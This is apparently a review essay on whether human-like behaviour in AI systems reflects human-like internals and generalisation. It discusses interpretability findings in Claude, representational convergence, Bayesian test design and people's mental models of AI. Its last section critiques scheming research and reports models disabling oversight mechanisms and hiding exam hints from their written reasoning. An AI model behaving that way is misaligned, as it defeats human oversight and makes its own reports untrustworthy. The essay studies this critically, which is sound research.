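Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked much more widely for unspoken intermediate steps of this kind in newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. It holds that many specialised brain processes run without our awareness, while a small selection of information enters a shared workspace. We can report that information, keep it in mind and use it for almost any task.

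To find anything similar in Claude, they looked for activations that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. Let h be the activations at one layer, and h_final those at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

records how a small change in h changes h_final, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying h by J and applying Claude's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make Claude say in general, and not just what it does in one sentence.

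When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented "spider" with the part for "ant", and Claude answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with such a hidden step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

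The "spider" activations might already have contained a little of the answer "8", so swapping them could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

The researchers also compared the part of the activations that the lens can read with the rest. The readable part accounted for 10–15% of the variation in the representations of the hidden steps. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they stopped the rest from influencing the readable part, swapping the rest changed the answer as predicted in 6% of trials.

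Claude uses this workspace for only some tasks. In one test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. After the strongest readable activations were removed, Claude could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less if it could write out its working, much as a person needs to remember less when using pencil and paper.

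The lens shows intermediate results, but not how the model calculates them. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking at successively later layers. A person would go through the same values. Opus could still get from 4 + 17 to 21 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised pair of digits, as the older Haiku model did for 36 + 59.

### How human the workspace is

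Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they point out that people, too, can often report the contents of their reasoning but not the automatic processes behind it, and sometimes invent explanations for what they did. Claude's story about carrying the 1 would be the same failing.

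They also describe large differences. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals in loops, while a transformer passes them through its layers once for each word. The theory predicts that the brain has specialised workspace cells, whereas Claude's workspace shares its units with everything else. About 25 of the readable directions are active at a time, but many describe the same thing, so this number cannot be compared directly with the three or four items that people can hold in mind. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer.

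Gurnee and colleagues add that Claude, like Centaur, can refer back to much earlier parts of a text. A limit on how much Claude can combine in one step may cause human-like errors, but we shouldn't expect it to lose track of a long story the way a tired reader might.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on language model internals, reviewed the evidence in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). He considers the evidence for a working memory strong, but thinks the lens is only a rough way to read it, partly because many concepts have no single-word name. He also tried the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. For some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, which would also happen if the two had similar representations. He thinks this explanation is unlikely overall, given the timing difference that Gurnee and colleagues found.

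Nanda also gives a reason to expect a working memory in any capable language model. A calculation with several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and if many later processes need a result, it helps to store it in a standard form. On this view, Claude and people both have a workspace because both need to store and reuse intermediate results, though they do so through very different mechanisms.

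### Whether networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument more generally, proposing that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The paper treats images and sentences as shadows of one reality, which good models of either should end up describing.

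Their measure of similarity asks which inputs a network treats as alike. For each input i, take the k inputs whose activations are closest to its own in network A, and call this set N_A(i). Do the same for network B. The similarity of the two networks is

average over i of (number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

If k is 10 and the two networks share four neighbours for a picture of a beach, that picture scores 0.4. To compare an image network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and checked whether pictures that were neighbours in the image network had captions that were neighbours in the language model.

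Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of image networks, even though the language models had learned only from text. Part of Huh and colleagues' explanation is that fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten, so networks that can do a hundred have less room to differ. They acknowledge that convergence is limited when the inputs carry different information. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

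Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and this chance score rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

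To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs so that each picture had the wrong caption, recalculated the score many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, scores that compare the whole arrangement of inputs no longer showed a clear trend towards convergence. Agreement on which inputs are near neighbours remained, but agreement on the distances between them did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement is still hard to interpret.

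Similar design may also account for some of the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Random networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone can't show that two networks represent the same reality. This measure is one of those that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but that finding is also a reason to be cautious about high scores. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, but they did not reason from it in similar ways.

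### Why similar representations can hide different algorithms

Two systems can have the same representation, meaning the information they have to work with at some point, and still use different algorithms to process it. Suppose two delivery companies have identical tables of the distances between their customers, so the tables would get a perfect similarity score. One company always drives to the nearest remaining customer, and the other compares every possible order. They choose the same route if all the customers live in one direction along a single road, but may choose different routes in a town.

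It isn't always clear what counts as a similar representation. Researchers who compare networks with brains often measure how differently each responds to the two pictures in a pair, repeat this for every pair, and check how well the two sets of measurements match. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that this method doesn't settle what the mechanism is, because the result depends on how one defines "differently".

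For example, suppose three units respond to a lemon with the activations (1, 2, 3), to an orange with (2, 4, 6) and to a tennis ball with (3, 2, 1). Correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, so it treats the lemon and the orange as identical and the lemon and the tennis ball as opposites. Ordinary distance takes strength into account, and puts the lemon 3.7 from the orange but only 2.8 from the tennis ball. Correlation suits a mechanism that uses only the pattern of activity, while distance suits one that also uses its strength. Grujičić points out that nobody has established which measure is relevant to recognising objects, so a high score on either can't show that a network and a brain share a mechanism.

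*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem about how to tell what a network represents. If a network responds in the same way to horses and to cows seen at dusk, its activity might represent "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow at dusk", with no mistakes. Similarity scores can't distinguish between these, and the paper suggests looking at how the system uses the representation in a task. The swaps in Othello networks and Claude are tests of that kind.

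### Few solutions, or human data

One likely source of the human-like internals is the task itself. AlphaZero and Leela had no human games to imitate, but they played the same game people do. If a sacrifice works only because of a check two moves later, any method that reliably finds the sacrifice must somehow take that check into account. Likewise, a network that has to predict legal Othello moves from any sequence of earlier ones will predict much better if it keeps track of the board.

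Claude also learned from text that already described the world in human concepts. Medical writing, for example, links symptoms through the names of diseases, so a model that represents pre-eclampsia can predict many different sentences about it. Human concepts are therefore useful to the model even where it could in principle have done without them.

Neither source guarantees a human method. A sum has one right answer but many good ways to reach it, and Claude did not carry when it added 36 and 59, even though its training text included explanations of carrying. A task forces a network towards a particular method only if the alternatives fail on its training examples. AlphaZero learned human chess concepts through self-play, but KataGo, which also learned through self-play, could not judge large rings, which hardly ever occurred in its games. Likewise, networks trained on random drives through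 Manhattan learned a usable map, while those trained on shortest routes mostly did not.

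## How much human-like behaviour should raise confidence in human-like generalisation

Networks with human-like internals and networks that relied on shortcuts often gave equally human-like answers on inputs similar to their training data. Researchers found the differences when they changed the inputs or examined the networks' internals.

| System | What looked human | Mechanism, as far as anyone knows | What revealed it | Did it generalise? |
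|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Judging which Go groups survive | Unsettled, but it treats closed rings differently | An adversary, and boards with the ring broken | Not to large rings |
| ResNet-50 | Naming objects in photographs | Texture and other small-scale detail | Conflicting cues, and pictures with one cue removed | Poorly, once that detail changed |
| Pneumonia detector | Reading X-rays | Signs of disease plus signs of the hospital | X-rays from another hospital system | Only the part based on disease |
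| BERT | Drawing conclusions from a sentence | Checking for shared words | Pairs where shared words mislead | No |
| Claude and Llama, adding | Correct sums, and Claude's account of carrying | Size and last digit found separately; numbers on circles | Changing activations | Yes, for sums of two small numbers |
| Taxi model, shortest routes | Directions like an expert driver's | A compass and little usable map | Forced detours | No |
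| Taxi model, random drives | Valid directions | A usable map with overlapping positions | Changing the internal position | Mostly |
| Centaur | Choosing as volunteers do | Unknown, but earlier choices matter a lot | Removing the task, and letting it play alone | To some new tasks, but not reliably when playing alone |
| Leela's network | Finding winning sacrifices | Look-ahead that later layers can override | Copying activations between boards | Mostly, but it rejects some wins it has found |

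A mechanism keeps working after conditions change if whatever it relies on still predicts the right answer, whether or not people use the same method. Hospital markers stop predicting pneumonia at a new hospital, and KataGo's way of judging groups breaks down on large rings. Adding numbers on circles is just as foreign to us, but it works for any two numbers.

Predicting that a system will stay correct is different from predicting that it will keep behaving like a person, mistakes included. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers more reliably than most people do in their heads, so the first prediction is safe for those sums. The second is unsafe because small language models have trouble with 147 + 255 for a reason that wouldn't affect a child working on paper. This difference matters to anyone who plans to catch a system's mistakes by looking where a person would make them, but not to someone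 who only wants correct sums.

### Confidence as odds

How much a piece of human-like behaviour should raise our confidence is a question of probability, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% confidence means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Take the claim that a system will respond to some stated range of new inputs as a competent person would. After we observe a piece of behaviour,

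new odds = old odds × P(behaviour if the claim is true) / P(behaviour if it is false)

As an example with invented figures, suppose we are 20% confident that a system generalises like a person, which is odds of 0.25. We give it an ordinary test, which a human-like system would pass with probability 0.95 and one that only imitates people on familiar material would pass with probability 0.90. If the system passes, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.95/0.90, or about 0.26, and our confidence rises to 21%. If we had instead used a novel test, which a human-like system would pass with probability 0.90 and any other system with probability 0.20, a pass would raise the odds to 0.25 × 0.90/0.20, or about 1.13, and our confidence to 53%.

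| Invented test | Chance of passing if human-like | Chance of passing if not | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% | 11% |
| Novel | 0.90 | 0.20 | 53% | 3% |

The novel test is slightly harder for a human-like system, but passing it is much stronger evidence that a system is human-like, because other systems rarely pass.

Passing more ordinary tests doesn't help much either. If each test were an independent trial, ten passes would raise our confidence from 20% to 30%. But tests of the same kind are rarely independent, because a mechanism that passes one tends to pass the others. Suppose that 90% of the mechanisms that don't generalise like a person would pass every ordinary test. Then even a thousand passes can't raise the likelihood ratio above 1/0.90, and our confidence stops at 22%. BERT's score on thousands of ordinary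 sentence pairs and KataGo's years of wins were both evidence of this kind.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real system, and the starting figure is also a judgement. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a much larger model of this type in *From cacophony to hierarchy* to assess whether AI systems are conscious. In their model, evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation carries more weight than surface evidence. But their illustrative assessments of current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. I expect similar disagreement about generalisation, so the formula is better for choosing between tests than for producing a probability to report.

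### Why training on human text weakens ordinary tests

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) uses the word "anthropomimetic" for AI systems whose design reliably leads users to treat them as having minds. Its main example is ChatGPT. The underlying model was not much more capable than earlier ones, but OpenAI had fine-tuned it for conversation, and the public responded quite differently. Shevlin asks whether users are right to attribute beliefs and desires to such systems, but their design also makes them harder to test. A system trained to sound like a person will probably sound like one whatever its mechanism, so P(behaviour if the claim is false) rises towards 1 and the behaviour becomes weaker evidence for the claim.

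Training on human text has this effect even before anyone tunes a model for conversation. The text contains the expected reply to most familiar questions and usually the expected explanation too, such as Claude's account of carrying the 1.

Human-like behaviour is weaker evidence of human-like generalisation when the test itself is in the training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses the use of language models in place of volunteers. If a model matches people because its training data described the experiment, the match is a poor guide to how it will behave in related scenarios that the data didn't cover. The paper cites a count which found that only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions with people's on novel scenarios.

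Rewording a scenario is an easy way to make it less familiar. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and found that models' judgements no longer consistently followed people's. Centaur and the Llama model it was built on stayed closer to people's judgements than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did. Centaur's extra training alone can't explain that advantage, since the original Llama model shared it.

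Language models imitate some kinds of human behaviour more easily than others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that they have reproduced people's behaviour in ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, and in Milgram's experiments on obedience. They failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most of the guesses because people err in different directions. The paper suggests that models may do better where people follow a shared social script than where their responses have to vary independently.

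### Evidence that counts for more

Errors are usually more informative than correct answers. Any accurate system will choose the right option on a five-option question, whatever its method. But if a system's errors have different causes from a person's and are spread evenly across the four wrong options, the two will choose the same wrong option on only a quarter of the questions they both get wrong. Repeated agreement on wrong answers is therefore unlikely to happen by chance, which is why error consistency remains a demanding test for image networks that already match people's shape bias. The argument is weaker for language models, because they can learn common mistakes from text people have written, just as they learn correct answers.

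Unfamiliar inputs can help distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs elsewhere, but only if they change something that a rival mechanism depends on. McCoy and colleagues could test for reliance on word overlap by swapping the subject and object in sentence pairs, but not by using longer words. Because the inputs need to be unfamiliar, a test also gets weaker with use, as Ullman's altered stories did once they were public.

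A similarity between an AI system and humans is harder to explain as imitation if nobody trained the system to have it. AlphaZero's representation of the bishop pair is one such similarity, whereas Centaur was trained to match volunteers' choices.

Causal evidence from inside a system can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same answers. Researchers obtained such evidence by moving Llama's intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary sum. One human-like component doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour, as Leela's rejected sacrifices show. But knowing a mechanism also lets us predict failures that we wouldn't expect from comparing the system with people, such as the sums that Baeumel and colleagues expected to go wrong.

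### How people extrapolate from one answer

Most users never run tests like these. They ask a model a few questions and judge from the answers what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this kind of inference with a human generalisation function. The function takes a question x′ and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief b that the model will answer another question x correctly.

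To measure how people generalise from one answer to another, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different one, and let them revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. People mostly kept their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers trained a version of BERT to find pairs that would change them. They collected 18,972 responses.

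People revised their beliefs in a predictable way. BERT predicted which pairs would change a belief with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more than right ones did, and BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Survey participants who saw a correct answer about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that the model could say which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed a man or one who took away his son's games as a punishment. Such inferences would often be sensible if the model were a person, but Llama-2 70B got the Hume question right and the stabbing question wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

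A more capable model can perform worse in practice if it leads people to expect too much of it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But if users correctly limit the first to arithmetic and trust the second with equal numbers of questions in all three subjects, the first gets everything right and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

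To look for this in real models, the researchers scored each belief b as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A larger α puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. It corresponds to a cautious user, who hands over a question only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a threshold of 99%, α is 99. The researchers then scaled the scores so that 1 is perfect.

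| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models tested, scored best at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

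The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people's confidence on those questions averaged a little over 60%. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only one or two percentage points of misplaced confidence. The scaling also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes does not improve GPT-4's score. The beliefs used in the table are BERT's estimates of what people would think, not answers from people who had used these models. The study shows that people extrapolate in a regular way and that models can violate their expectations, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that better models are more dangerous to rely on.

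There seems to be no direct replication, and the models are now old, but in related experiments people also expected AI to be more like us than it is. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices involving risk, delay, generosity and strategy, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People who had used AI more did not predict better. When the researchers asked people to predict other people's choices, they were substantially more accurate, so the participants weren't simply bad at predicting choices.

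People can also underrate a system by treating it as human. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it performs badly overall, although it may not be. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation probably leads people to overrate some systems and underrate others. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that feedback from repeated use doesn't fully correct these misjudgements, because a system's true capability is hard to learn.

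### Whether hard tasks leave few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend a much stronger inference from success to similarity. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, which they call the contravariance principle. Two systems that succeed at a hard task are therefore likely to be alike inside. On this view, success at a hard enough task should noticeably raise the odds that a system works like a human, because few non-human mechanisms could succeed at it.

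The main evidence comes from vision. In a 2014 study, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects, without any brain data, and compared it with neural recordings from monkeys. The network's highest layer predicted 48.5% of the variation in the activity of neurons in a late visual area, about twice as much as models not optimised for the task. Its intermediate layers best predicted activity in an intermediate visual area. These matches would be surprising if many different mechanisms could recognise objects equally well.

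Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn part of the principle into theorems. Call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activations of one into those of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units correspond. Let d be the number of units in a layer of network A, and let m be the smallest number of units that any network of this design must use there to do the task. If A and another network B are weakly aligned at that layer and the next one, then

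share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m / d

For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task can't be done with fewer than 600, at least 60% of them have counterparts. This is because each unit in use bends the network's response at a particular point, and a linear formula can't remove or move a bend. A further theorem covers "minimal" networks, which have no redundant units. If two of these are weakly aligned at the last layer, their earlier layers are strongly aligned too. There are exceptions, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one.

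Yamins and Nayebi say it remains open whether real networks and brains are anywhere near minimal, and whether training happens to favour the exceptions. The two networks that draw the same skull illustrate why minimality matters. Their outputs match, but drawing one picture is an easy task that many different internal arrangements could perform.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems imply little about new situations. They concern activations on the task's own inputs, and two networks that match on all of those can still differ on other inputs. Go is as hard as any task in the table, but its difficulty lies in ordinary positions, which rarely require a network to judge large rings correctly. The theorems also require the networks' last layers to agree closely, which is a stronger condition than both networks scoring well. People and image networks often disagree about which distorted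 pictures they can recognise, so we can't assume such close agreement between them.

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko objects that success at the same task is weak evidence that two systems work alike if they came to do it in different ways. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The radiator heats just as well, and both warm up when connected to electricity. But the bulb's mechanism was designed to produce light, and a model built only to produce heat would miss that. Likewise, human brains play chess using abilities that evolved for other purposes, so it would be astonishing if they computed moves as a dedicated chess program does.

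An earlier version of her argument, *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, applies it to object recognition. Sight surely evolved partly to identify things, but in moving scenes and to guide action, rather than to sort photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Systems with different origins can still be similar, since Leela's network looks ahead as human players do. But the objection does mean that the shared task has to be the one that shaped both systems, and "recognising objects" may refer to two different tasks.

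### Fair comparisons and human yardsticks

Differences in behaviour can mislead as easily as similarities. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it tries to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, have such poor control of their hands that they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

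Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or adapt the task to each. In one such comparison, blurring pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP removed part of the difference between the network's errors and people's.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone argues that we can be more confident the difference is real because the test removed the obvious handicap.

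However, the unfair comparison may be the relevant one for predicting how a system will behave in use. A network that would agree with people on blurred pictures will still disagree with them if its owners give it sharp ones. Firestone's advice is suited to finding out what a system has learned, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the system also needs to know how it performs under the conditions it will face.

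The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf go further and argue that judging competence by whether a system uses human methods is itself a bias. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a related habit that he calls the mimicry trap. People acknowledge behaviour that would ordinarily count as a sign of intelligence, but call it imitation and so deny that it is evidence. He finds this habit in debates about animals and language models, and in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley.

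A model that adds correctly by representing numbers as points on circles can add, even if it doesn't carry digits as people do. But we can still doubt that its mistakes will be like ours. The claim that a system is merely imitating people is empty only if no result could count against it. Critics can make the claim testable by saying in advance which inputs an imitator would get wrong, as McCoy and colleagues did for BERT. Correct answers on those inputs would refute the claim.

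### Claims about motives

Mistakes matter more when we explain a model's behaviour by a motive, because a motive is supposed to carry over to new situations. If a model disables a monitoring program because it wants to avoid control, we should expect it to look for other ways of avoiding control. If it was instead continuing a familiar kind of story or obeying an emphatic instruction, we should expect its behaviour to change when the story or the instruction changes.

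*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" ("covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals") with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and observers took it as a new phrase. They rarely asked how often such a combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that the chimpanzee Nim would one day interpret for him in the jungle, recorded all of Nim's sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, as Hans's questioners had prompted the horse. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. Nim might just have been signing whatever tended to bring food.

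Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions and no clear account of other possible explanations. They also separate propensity, what a system tends to do unprompted, from capability, what it can do if told to. Calling a model a schemer implies that it has goals its developers don't want, that it pursues them without instructions, and that it knows this and hides it, and one output rarely supports all of these claims.

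In one experiment, the prompt gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different and that it could disable an oversight mechanism, which it sometimes did. A system with a stubborn goal of its own might act this way, but so might one that took the prompt literally. Because the behaviour is likely under both explanations, it barely changes their relative odds. Running the same scenario without the emphatic wording would better distinguish them.

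Other experiments gave models a hint about the answer to an exam question. The models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time, which some researchers interpreted as an attempt to deceive. Claude's mistaken account of carrying suggests that the models may instead have had no insight into what changed their answers. Without further evidence of concealment, attributing the omission to a wish to hide the hint would repeat the ascription fallacy that critics found in readings of Centaur. Such evidence could be that a model omits the hint only when it has something to gain, or that altering certain activations changes whether it mentions the hint.

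None of this makes scheming implausible. Summerfield and colleagues give reasons it could arise: training often rewards something slightly different from what developers want, models can form intermediate goals that nobody gave them, and human writing contains many schemes that models can copy. They ask for better methods because they take the danger seriously. Their criticisms apply to studies published by mid-2025.

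The possibility that a model is only imitating is also less reassuring here than it was for arithmetic, because a model that disables its monitoring when a situation resembles a thriller has still disabled it. The model's motives affect where we should expect the behaviour next and which changes to training might stop it, but developers who see the behaviour in a realistic setting have reason to act before anyone settles the dispute over motives.
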